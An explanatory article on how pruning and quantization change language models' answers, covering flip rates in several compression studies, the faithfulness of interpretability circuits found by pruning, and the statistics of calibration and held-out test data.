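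Of the Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, only the two largest (8 billion and 14 billion) clearly lost more accuracy in the open format than in multiple choice. In the smaller ones, pruning reduced multiple-choice accuracy at least as much, so an ordinary benchmark would have revealed the damage. Using calibration text from many languages instead of only English improved the pruned model in both formats, but the difference between the formats stayed at about 44 points.

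### A pruned model at work

Benchmarks also leave out the rules an answer must follow when other software uses it. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, tested pruned mixture-of-experts models on five jobs that language models do at Hostinger, the web-hosting company where both work, with 2,000 test cases per job. They scored each expert by the average size of its output, weighted by how strongly the router had selected it, and deleted the lowest-scoring quarter or half of the experts in each layer.

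For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, deleting a quarter of the experts gave these scores:

| Task | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Detect whether a text mentions colours or fonts | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Copy a brand name from a description | 64.8 | 68.7 |
| Put a product in a shop category | 81.7 | 80.7 |
| Describe a domain name in a given language | 93.5 | 80.5 |
| Write an email template | 70.2 | 71.1 |

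The 1.0-point drop on product categories is small enough to be chance. The pruned model failed about 96 cases (4.8%) that the original had passed, and passed about 76 (3.8%) that the original had failed. Correctness therefore flipped on 8.6% of cases, but the category itself changed on 22%. Another language model judged the categories and could accept more than one for the same product, so many of the changes were from one acceptable category to another. Some of those changes could still be a nuisance for a shop owner who wants similar products to stay together.

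The average over the five tasks fell by only 1.9 points, from 81.8 to 79.9, even though domain descriptions got 13 points worse. The pass rate for descriptions in languages other than English fell from 92.6% to 76.6%. For English it rose from 98.2% to 99.4%, so a test in English alone would have shown a slight improvement.

One of the new mistakes was to begin a description in English and continue in the requested language, as in "This dominio es". The instructions, written in English, required a description that starts with "This domain is", translated into the requested language, and the pruned model more often copied the start of that phrase without translating it. The share of non-English descriptions with this mistake rose from 3.3% to 11.5%. The mistake accounts for 37% of the loss in those languages. English descriptions can't contain it, so part of the difference between languages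 comes from the task itself. The calibration text was also at least 68% English, and Rasymas and Kvedaras can't tell how much that contributed.

Deleting half of the experts lowered the email score from 70.2 to 45.3. A template scored zero if it broke any of five basic rules, such as being readable by the program that receives it or fitting on a phone screen. The share of templates that broke at least one rule rose from 11.3% to 40.8%. The ones that passed were nearly as good as before, averaging 76.5 compared with 79.2. The overall score of 45.3 therefore combines a majority of templates that were still good with many that scored zero. In 102 of the 2,000 cases, up from 6, the model kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

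The email scores also depended heavily on one rule. Under the company's normal scoring, the original model got only 26.1 because it often left out the outermost HTML tag. Deleting a quarter of the experts happened to make this omission less common, and the score rose to 51.3, so pruning appeared to nearly double the quality of the templates. For the scores in the table, Rasymas and Kvedaras accepted templates without the tag.

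Nobody outside the company can repeat the study because the data are private. Rasymas and Kvedaras also pruned each model only once at each level, and a different calibration sample might have moved the losses elsewhere. According to them, though, Ali and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026, in which a pruned mixture-of-experts model could keep its multiple-choice accuracy while its scores on mathematics and code collapsed.

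### Pruning and quantization at the same size

The flip rates from these studies can't show whether pruning or quantization changes more answers, because the models, questions and amounts of compression differ. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) compared the two methods on one model, Laya, which has 421 million weights. Laya reads a text and a question and gives a probability to each of several named options, but doesn't write text. Khan and Tiwari compressed it in many ways and counted how often it chose a different option than it did at full precision.

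When they compressed the model to 600 mebibytes, the best form of quantization changed 1.5% of its choices and the best form of layer deletion changed 11.9%. Rerunning the original model with different batch sizes or a different order of questions changed none of its 2,294 choices, so numerical noise can't explain the difference. They cite an earlier comparison by Kuzmin and colleagues, who also found quantization better in most settings but measured accuracy rather than changed choices.

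Quantization can still do more damage when done badly. A standard 8-bit mode in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, changed 30% of Laya's choices. Nearly all of the damage came from one kind of layer, and keeping those layers at full precision cut the figure to 2.9%. At 4 bits, using one scale for each table of weights changed 76% of the choices, while using a separate scale for every 32 weights changed 5.5%.

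The questions mattered too. Khan and Tiwari used 1,221 synthetic questions of the kinds that Laya had seen in training and 800 from public benchmarks, which were unfamiliar to it:

| Change to the model | Choices changed, familiar questions | Choices changed, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers (bfloat16) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 6-bit weights | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 4-bit weights | 4.3% | 21.4% |
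| Six layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% |

Laya did little better than guessing on the unfamiliar questions, so its decision margins there were probably small. Testing only on familiar questions would have made deleting six layers look safer than using 6-bit weights, although the deletion changed more choices on the unfamiliar ones.

The layer deletion also made the model's confidence less accurate, even on familiar questions, which the flip rate didn't show. On the synthetic questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. A program that passes uncertain cases to a person would then have passed on the wrong ones, or the wrong number of them. Khan and Tiwari reduced the gap to 3.6% by rescaling all the model's scores with one constant, which doesn't change any of its choices.

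Felicio found that the flip rate is close to the mean total variation. This was also true for Laya after quantization, with a median ratio of 0.92, but not after layer deletion.

These results may not carry over to large language models. Laya is small and has a different design, and language models wrote all the labels for the synthetic questions. Pruning had a different effect even on a second model of the same general type. Deleting six layers changed 21.4% of that model's choices, compared with 3.7% of Laya's over all the questions, while 4-bit quantization affected the two about equally.

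### Refusals

Multiple-choice tests, reading questions and email templates don't show whether a compressed model still refuses dangerous requests. A model has to write a refusal itself, not pick one from a list. The flip rate on ordinary questions may not apply to dangerous requests, where the original model's decision margins could be larger or smaller.

A pruned model can also keep the same refusal rate while refusing different requests. For example, it might comply with 20 dangerous requests that the original refused, and refuse 20 others that the original answered. To find the dangerous requests it now complies with, a tester has to give both models the same requests and read the answers that changed from a refusal to compliance.

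## When a network is pruned to a circuit that should explain it

Interpretability researchers prune a network to find out how it does a particular task. They look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to carry out the task, and switch off everything else. If the circuit alone scores about as well as the whole network, they take this as evidence that the network does the task the same way. The score is usually an average over many inputs, so a circuit can pass this test and still give different outputs from the whole network on most inputs.

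The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues called this task indirect object identification and described the circuit for it as a set of attention heads and the connections between them.

### Switching off the rest of the network

Researchers call it ablation when they switch off part of a network. They mostly do it in one of three ways:

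- Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the part's average output over some collection of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the output that the part produced on a different input, usually a "corrupted" version of the first. For the sentence above, this could be "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

The choice of ablation affects what the circuit has to do. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies between inputs. All the sentences in this task call for a name, so these methods keep the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to pick the right one. Zero ablation deletes that information, so the circuit must also contain whatever makes the model predict a name.

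A circuit is faithful to the extent that it reproduces what the full model does on the task. Wang and colleagues measured this with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let $d_M(x)$ be the full model's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one on prompt $x$, and let $d_C(x)$ be the same difference when only the circuit is active. The share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers is

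$$\frac{\mathrm{mean}\; d_C(x)}{\mathrm{mean}\; d_M(x)} \times 100\%.$$

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit reproduced, on average, 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. But they had defined the circuit by its connections and tested it by ablating whole heads, which left some connections outside the circuit active. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the average rose to nearly 150%. Few single prompts came close to 100%, and some exceeded 10,000%. The most extreme percentages probably come from prompts where the full model hardly preferred either name, because dividing by a number near zero gives a huge result.

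### How the averages can match

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, while the circuit's is 5 on the first and 1 on the second. Both averages are 3, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average logit difference, although it recovers 500% on the first prompt and 20% on the second. Averaging the percentages for each prompt can also hide errors, since 150% and 50% average to 100%.

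Niels and Iván, two participants in a training programme for alignment researchers, examined the general form of this test. In that form, a circuit $C$ counts as faithful to a model $M$ if $|F(C)-F(M)|$ is small, where $F$ is a score such as accuracy or average logit difference. $F$ averages over cases before the subtraction, so differences in opposite directions cancel.

Parts of the network can also cancel each other out. In one example, component A does the task perfectly, a second component always outputs +1, and a third always outputs −1. A alone scores 1, the same as the whole network, so it passes as a faithful circuit. But A with only one of the other two scores 0, so the full network works only because those two cancel.

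In another example, component B1 does half of the task and suppresses B2, which could do the same job. If B1 is missing, B2 takes over. A circuit that contains B2 instead of B1 gets a perfect score, even though B2 contributes nothing in the intact network. Wang and colleagues found backup components like this in GPT-2.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a stricter test because the researcher also has to state a hypothesis about what each part of the circuit computes. The test replaces a part's value with its value on another input, chosen so that the replacement shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true. It also replaces the values of all the parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis. But researchers often judge the result by average loss, and *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) shows how a false hypothesis can then get a perfect score.

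Take a program that should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1. The program adds them correctly but then adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last number. To test this, causal scrubbing replaces the last number at random, with four equally likely outcomes:

| Last number | Replaced by | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
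| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The average error is 2 both before and after the replacements, so the false hypothesis passes. But the output changes by 2 in half of the cases, and comparing the two outputs directly would give an average change of 1 instead of 0. The changes in error cancel only because the program was already wrong. If it had no error to begin with, the replacements could only add error. Circuits therefore need the most care when the model does the task badly.

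The article recommends looking at the loss on single inputs. In the discussion below it, one researcher objected to requiring a match on every input, arguing that an explanation of why a model does well on average shouldn't be penalized for failing to reproduce random interference between the model's parts. Another answered that a part with no net effect on the test data may determine how the model behaves on other data. The second argument is stronger when the claim is about how the model does the task, because the circuit should then explain any part that changes the model's answers.

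### Three circuits, input by input

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, compared three published circuits with their full models on individual inputs. The first is the circuit for indirect object identification. The second, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where any number above 94 makes sense. The third comes from a small model with four layers of attention heads. It reads a Python function whose documentation describes some of the parameters, and has to name the next one.

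The documentation circuit looked good on average. Heimersheim and Janiak, who found it, reported that it gave the right parameter on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model.

For each input, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured the KL divergence between the full model's probabilities and the circuit's. They used resample ablation and paired the inputs with corrupted ones in two ways. In the matched pairs, the corrupted input stayed close to the original, as in the earlier studies. For instance, the names changed but the place and the gift stayed the same. In the mixed pairs, any input could go with any corrupted input for the same task. Each row of the table covers a million pairs:

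| Task | Pairs | Mean KL | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | matched | 0.59 | 0.42 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Indirect object | mixed | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Documentation | matched | 1.38 | 1.11 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Documentation | mixed | 3.91 | 3.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | matched | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Later year | mixed | 2.09 | 2.07 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

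When the full model is almost certain of one answer, a KL of $k$ means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about $e^{-k}$. For the indirect object task with matched pairs, the mean KL of 0.59 corresponds to a probability of about 55%, the 99th percentile to 8%, and the maximum to 0.015%. The maximum KL is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. But even the mean suggests a poor match, since a circuit that reproduced a nearly certain model would give the right name a probability far above 55%.

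The failures occur on ordinary sentences. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The full model predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. In all ten of the worst matched pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for this task, the circuit predicts the giver instead of the receiver.

Seven of these ten sentences are about a kiss or a necklace, although the inputs contain eight gifts, including a bone and a computer. The researchers suspect that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. When they grouped the mixed pairs by gift, the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces in the upper percentiles, but it also did badly on some other gifts and combinations of gift and place. They haven't identified the parts responsible, so the romantic explanation remains a guess.

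The circuit for later years did much better. With matched pairs, the most likely answers in its ten worst cases were all valid. Its predictions still differed from the full model's. After "1520 to 15", GPT-2's most likely continuations were the round numbers 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. A test that only checked whether the second year was later would miss this difference, and the circuit doesn't explain why GPT-2 rates round numbers as more likely.

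### The circuit or the replacement

The corrupted input can also influence the answer, so a large KL doesn't by itself show that the circuit is wrong. In the documentation task with mixed pairs, seven of the ten worst cases used the same corrupted input, a function with parameters called "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit answered "file", which wasn't a parameter in the function it was supposed to read. The name must have come from the corrupted input through parts of the network outside the circuit.

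This is still evidence against the circuit. If the parts outside it didn't matter to the task, replacing their outputs couldn't have changed the answer. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso make a similar argument for using mixed pairs in the indirect object task, since the explanation by Wang and colleagues doesn't mention the place or the gift. But a network that receives pieces of two unrelated sentences is in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the mixture may cause some of its errors. Wang and colleagues also tested their circuit only with the place and the gift held fixed.

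Most of the divergence depends on how inputs are paired with corrupted inputs. Matched pairs lower the mean KL from 5.15 to 0.59 for the indirect object task and from 2.09 to 0.08 for the later-years task. The worst matched cases are therefore better evidence about the circuits. In seven of the ten worst for the indirect object task, the wrong name doesn't appear in the corrupted input, so the circuit can't have copied it from there. Instead, the circuit failed to rule out a name in its own input sentence, which the full model does successfully.

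In the mixed results, two of the ten worst cases for the indirect object task have a KL above 13, even though the circuit's most likely token is the right name. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the circuit's most likely token always has a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. If the full model is nearly certain of the same token, the KL can't be much above $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$. Either the tokens or the KL values in that list must be wrong. The outputs listed for the matched pairs fit their KL values, but the highest value listed is 7.07, not 8.83, so that list may come from a different sample.

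The mixed experiment could help separate the two causes, because it paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted inputs. An input that fails with nearly every corrupted input points to a gap in the circuit. If one corrupted input causes failures on nearly every input, as the function with "file" in it may do, the cause is the replacement. The ten worst pairs alone can't show how common each pattern is.

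### Circuits in weight-sparse models

A circuit in an ordinary network can be hard to read because each neuron has many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most of their weights at zero. They began with all the weights in use and set more of the smallest ones to zero as training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero in the sparsest models. The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

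For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15. The search gives every neuron and channel a switch, and adjusts the switches to reduce both the loss and the number of parts left on. The parts it switches off are held at their average output over the training data. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

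Some pruned circuits are small enough to follow by hand. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron reacts to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer, but this loss is an average. A circuit with a loss of 0.05 on 99% of the inputs and 10 on the rest would also average about 0.15, even though it would give the right answer a probability of only 0.005% on that last 1%. The loss also compares the circuit with the right answer, not with the full model, so a circuit can lower its loss by being right where the full model is wrong.

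Gao and colleagues therefore also tested their circuits by ablating them and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task collapsed. This shows that the parts in the circuit matter, but not that they do the same thing in the full network as in the circuit alone.

The best evidence for the circuit is that it correctly predicted a mistake in the full model. The circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. In a very long list, this average should become too weak, and the model should close one bracket where it needs two. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit that only matched the average score would have been unlikely to predict a new mistake in the full model.

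Gao and colleagues also concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Replacing the switched-off parts with values from random training text hurt the circuits' performance much more than mean ablation did. They argue that this matters little, because moving a network into an unusual state should harm its score more often than help it.

### A replication with a nonsense task

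A 2026 replication tested the method on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two of the three tasks, with mixed results on the third. The circuits looked readable, but several further tests suggested that they didn't show what the full models were doing.

A small circuit with a low loss can describe a task that the model doesn't do. One task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". The replication then replaced these answers with nonsense, using "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts with a loss below 0.05, compared with about 10 parts for a similar loss on the real task. The model probably had parts that detected whether a name was male or female, and the search connected them to answers the model would never normally give.

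Some parts also changed roles after pruning. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the circuit. In the pronoun task, one attention head attended mainly to the name in the full model but equally to every word in the circuit. It still worked there only because the remaining parts carried almost no signal from words other than the name. The circuit therefore didn't show how the full model located the name.

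A harder task was to predict the pronoun for the first of two people, such as "him" in a sentence where Leo does something and Mia then urges him. The search used only sentences in which one person was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by ignoring the first name and choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second. This shortcut always fails when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it wasn't relying on the shortcut. Of the replication's 100 searches from different starting points, 77 reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on the same-gender sentences.

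These results weaken the argument that unusual states should usually harm the score. The search chooses which parts to switch off by trying many combinations, rather than at random, and keeps those that give a good score, including any in which the damage happens to help.

One way this can happen is through a step that rescales the network's internal signals to a standard size. Pruning weakens the signals, so this step amplifies them more and can turn a small push toward the right answer into a large one. Fixing the amplification at its original strength made the circuits much larger. They then generalised better to same-gender sentences in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller.

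The replication isn't a direct test of the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. It used different tasks, and it used zero ablation instead of mean ablation because zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 parts for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

Another remedy is to switch off only some of the parts outside the circuit, chosen either at random or to do the most damage. If those parts don't matter, switching off any selection should leave the answer unchanged. In the example with the components +1 and −1, switching off only one ruins the score, which reveals a dependence that switching off both would hide. A search for the most damaging selection could make even a good circuit fail by exploiting noise on single inputs. Requiring one selection for a whole batch of inputs limits this.

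### The inputs a circuit answers for

A pruned model that people use has to handle whatever they send it, but a circuit is meant to explain only one task. It doesn't matter, for example, that the indirect object circuit can't translate French or write code. A failure counts against a circuit only if it occurs on an input that the circuit is meant to cover, and researchers have to declare those inputs before they start searching for the circuit.

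"Indirect object identification" is too vague as a declaration of the inputs a claim covers. The inputs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used contain only eight gifts, and a circuit that works for all of them might fail when someone gives a letter. The declaration also has to cover the replacement inputs, because a circuit can be faithful when only the names change and unfaithful when the place and the gift change too. In the pronoun task, a circuit that takes the shortcut always predicts the right answer if the claim covers only pairs of opposite gender, but it is wrong if the claim is about how the model chooses pronouns in general.

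A circuit that gets more answers right than the full model has failed to reproduce some of the model's mistakes, which are part of the behavior it was supposed to explain. Someone who prunes a model for release may be pleased by the same improvement.

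## What held-out data can show about rare, large changes

Testers can't run a pruned model on every input it will receive in use, so they run it on a sample. How much the results show about other inputs depends on the sample's source and size. Even a very large sample can miss the worst case, so testers can also search for inputs on which the pruned and original models disagree, or try to prove a limit on how far apart their outputs can be.

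### Keeping three sets of cases apart

People who prune a model need separate cases for each of three decisions. They use calibration data to decide what to remove, selection data to choose among the pruned versions, and test data to decide whether the chosen version is good enough to use.

Methods such as SparseGPT keep each layer's output close to the original on the calibration data, so a test on the same text would make the damage look too small. Similar text can have this effect too. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, compressed nine language models with ten samples of calibration data from each of five sources. These are their averages for LLaMA-7B after SparseGPT removed half its weights:

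| Source of calibration data | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Mean accuracy on ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.96 | 52.0% |
| RedPajama (mixed sources) | 10.71 | 53.3% |
| RefinedWeb (web pages) | 10.91 | 54.0% |
| C4 (web pages) | 11.06 | 53.9% |
| News articles | 11.32 | 52.5% |

Calibrating on Wikipedia gave the best perplexity on Wikipedia text but the worst accuracy on the tasks, so anyone who chose a version by its Wikipedia perplexity would have picked the least accurate one.

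The effect can be much larger. *GRASPrune* (2026) describes a structured pruning method and compares three sources of calibration data for LLaMA-2-7B. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, perplexity was 14.93 when the calibration text came from the same collection, and 42.52 and 48.18 when it came from the other two sources. Yet the version calibrated on the Penn Treebank had the lowest average accuracy on five tasks, 58.6% against 61.2% and 61.4%.

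Using held-out cases to choose a version also makes them unreliable for estimating how often that version fails. Suppose someone makes 20 pruned versions, each of which fails on 10% of a high-stakes group of cases, and tests them all on the same 20 cases from that group. Each version has a $0.9^{20}\approx 12\%$ chance of passing all 20. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one does so is more than 90%. The tester would probably pick that version and report no failures, although it fails as often as the others. Real versions share many failures, which makes such a lucky result less likely, but the tester still needs fresh cases to check whether the chosen version was lucky.

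When a tester finds a failure, adds similar cases to the calibration data and prunes again, the repaired cases can show that the repair worked, but the tester can no longer use them to estimate how often the model fails on unrepaired cases. Near-duplicates, such as several questions about the same document, should also stay together in one set. Otherwise some test cases would be new only in their wording.

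### What "representative" means

Test data is representative if it has the same mix of cases as the model will process in use. For a model that sorts a shop's products into categories, a random sample of recent products would be close to representative. A public benchmark usually isn't, because nobody chose its questions to match what one shop sells.

Researchers often want calibration data that resembles the model's training text. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024) notes that developers may not publish this text, or may withdraw it later, and proposes having the original model generate the calibration data. The generated text may represent the training data well, but it doesn't show what users will ask.

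A random sample also contains few rare cases. If a group makes up 1% of use, a sample of 2,000 has about 20 of its members. A tester who cares about that group should collect more of them and correct for this when computing the overall average. Let $w_g$ be the share of group $g$ in use and $\hat r_g$ the rate of harmful flips measured in that group. The estimated rate in use is

$$\hat r = \sum_g w_g\,\hat r_g.$$

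Suppose the tester collects 500 cases from the rare group and 1,500 others. Harmful flips occur in 100 of the rare cases (20%) and 30 of the others (2%). The unweighted rate is $130/2000 = 6.5\%$, about three times too high. The weighted rate is $0.01\times 20\% + 0.99\times 2\% = 2.18\%$.

The extra cases make the rare group's rate far more precise at little cost to the overall rate:

| | Standard error, rare group | Standard error, overall rate |
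|---|---|---|
| 2,000 cases at random | 8.9 points | 0.33 points |
| 500 rare, 1,500 others | 1.8 points | 0.36 points |

The group rates remain useful if the mix of cases changes. If the rare group grew to 10% of use, the same measurements would give an overall rate of 3.8%. But this works only for groups that the tester thought of and can recognise, and only if the cases sampled from each group resemble those that occur in use.

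### How much the calibration sample matters

Testing one pruned version of a model reveals little about another if the choice of calibration data changes the result, and Williams and Aletras found that it can change it a lot. With ten different samples from C4, LLaMA-7B pruned by SparseGPT scored between 66.4% and 73.0% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Vicuna-7B, calibrated on news articles, ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%, though its perplexity hardly varied (12.72, standard deviation 0.18).

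Averaging over the tasks hides much of this variation. The gap in mean accuracy between the best and worst of the 50 calibration samples for each model was 2.4 to 4.8 points for SparseGPT and 0.6 to 2.9 points for Wanda. It was smaller for the quantization methods, GPTQ (0.9 to 1.6) and SpQR (0.6 to 1.0), perhaps because quantization did less damage overall.

In *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024) found instead that calibration data mattered when quantizing the older OPT models but had much less effect on newer ones. Singh reports that even calibrating on random punctuation barely changed accuracy. Paglieri and colleagues also questioned Williams and Aletras's earlier results, because most of the differences were within two standard deviations.

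That objection is weak for pruning. Two random draws from the same bell-shaped distribution fall within two standard deviations of each other 84% of the time, so the draw can matter even when two results are that close. For someone who prunes a model once, the important figure is the standard deviation, which was 4.7 points for Vicuna-7B on BoolQ. Some data sources also differed clearly. In the table above, RefinedWeb beat Wikipedia by 2.0 points, four times the larger of their two standard deviations. The objection is more convincing for quantization, where the sources often differed by only a few tenths of a point.

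Singh compared the quantization methods GPTQ and AWQ to answer a narrower question, whether a new calibration sample from the same source can change which method looks better. Singh tested four language models on MMLU and GSM8K, with the rules for judging the outcome set in advance. Both methods used the same five calibration samples, each containing 128 text sequences from C4. The table shows, in percentage points, the gap between the methods' average accuracies and how far each method's accuracy varied over the five samples.

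| Model and test | Gap | GPTQ range | AWQ range | Ranking reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.8 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 3.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.5 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | yes |
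| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | yes |

In five of the eight settings, GPTQ was better with at least one sample and AWQ with at least one other. Such reversals are likely when two methods are close. If they were equally good, all five samples would favour the same method only one time in 16. Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where Singh used only 1,000 problems. A different set of problems might also have changed the order.

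Averaging over the five samples helped. When Singh repeatedly resampled both the questions and the calibration runs, the order of the averages stayed the same more than 95% of the time in six of the eight settings. Singh cautions that this doesn't show that five samples are enough in general.

Singh argues that the two earlier papers can both be right, since a method's accuracy can be stable and still vary by more than the small gap between two methods. This explains the reversals but doesn't fully settle the disagreement, because the variation in two recent models is hard to call stable. GPTQ's accuracy on MMLU varied by 4.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 6.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B.

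### Calibration data in recent pruning studies

Heavy pruning makes the choice of calibration data more important. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B. They divided the pruned model's score on each test by the original's and averaged these ratios within each of four kinds of task. "Balanced" is an equal mixture of general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics. Every source supplied the same number of text sequences.

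| Calibration data | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Balanced | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

The pruned model lost almost all its ability to write code when C4, the usual choice, was used for calibration. The commonsense tests did not show this loss. Xu, Xing and colleagues compared four calibration sources on those tests, and accuracy varied by only 2.85 points.

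They describe the effect that Williams and Aletras found as modest, although Williams and Aletras called it substantial. Part of the difference between the studies comes from the amount of pruning. Averaged over the four kinds of task, Balanced beat C4 by 4.6 points when SparseGPT removed 30% of the weights and by 18.8 points when it removed 60%. The advantage also depends on the pruning method. With Wanda at 60%, it was only 3.8 points, and all versions did badly on code.

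Adding code to the calibration data is an obvious way to protect a model's ability to write code, once someone has thought of that skill. The Balanced mixture also did better on tests that weren't used to design it, so its advantage isn't just a result of matching the test. But pruning could still remove a skill outside the four categories, as it removed the ability to write code when C4 was the calibration data, if nobody tests for it.

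Studies of mixture-of-experts models found similar trade-offs. *AIMER* (2026) compared several mixtures of C4 and code for choosing which experts to delete, and none was best for every ability. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), a pruned model calibrated on mathematics scored 40.8% on a mathematics test and 58.5% on MMLU, while one calibrated on C4 scored 38.9% and 61.7%. These results are preliminary, and they are hard to interpret because all the pruned versions scored higher than the unpruned baseline.

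Some methods depend much less on the sample. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) found that ShortGPT, which deletes whole layers, removed the same layers whichever dataset was used. SliceGPT, another structured method, was highly sensitive to the data. It improved sharply when calibration examples rose from 128 to 512 and hardly at all beyond 1,024. Consistency alone doesn't protect a model, though, because a method that always removes the same layers will also damage the same abilities every time. ShortGPT, for example, left Llama2-7B unable to summarise news articles.

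### When no failures appear

Suppose a tester finds no failures among the 20 members of the 1% group in a sample of 2,000 cases. If the true failure rate in the group is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{20}$. The largest rate that still gives it a probability of 5% satisfies

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%.$$

None of the 20 cases failed, so with 95% confidence the failure rate in the group is at most 13.9%. A model that fails on one in eight members of the group would pass this test about 7% of the time. If one of the 20 cases had failed, the limit would have been 21.6%.

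For larger samples without a failure, the limit is close to $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3:

| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The number of test cases needed to find a failure grows in proportion to the failure's rarity. A failure that affects one case in 10,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in a random sample of 2,000. A tester needs almost 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the failure occurs only in a recognisable group that makes up 1% of use, it affects one in 100 cases in that group, and 299 cases from the group give the same 95% chance.

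These limits hold for one group at a time. If a tester checks ten groups independently, each with a 5% risk that the limit is too low, the risk that at least one limit is too low can reach 40%. Allowing each group a risk of 0.5% keeps this overall risk at or below 5%. A group with no failures then needs 528 cases instead of 299 to support a limit of 1%.

### The largest observed change and the 99th percentile

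The same arithmetic works for the size of a change. Let $D$ be the change on a case drawn at random from use, measured by any distance between the two models' outputs, and let $q$ be its 99th percentile. For simplicity, suppose that exactly 1% of cases have a change above $q$. One random case falls at or below $q$ with probability 0.99, and all of $n$ independent cases do so with probability $0.99^n$. The largest observed change therefore exceeds $q$ with 95% confidence once

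$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 299. If the largest total variation among 299 cases is 0.2, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of cases in use change by more than 0.2.

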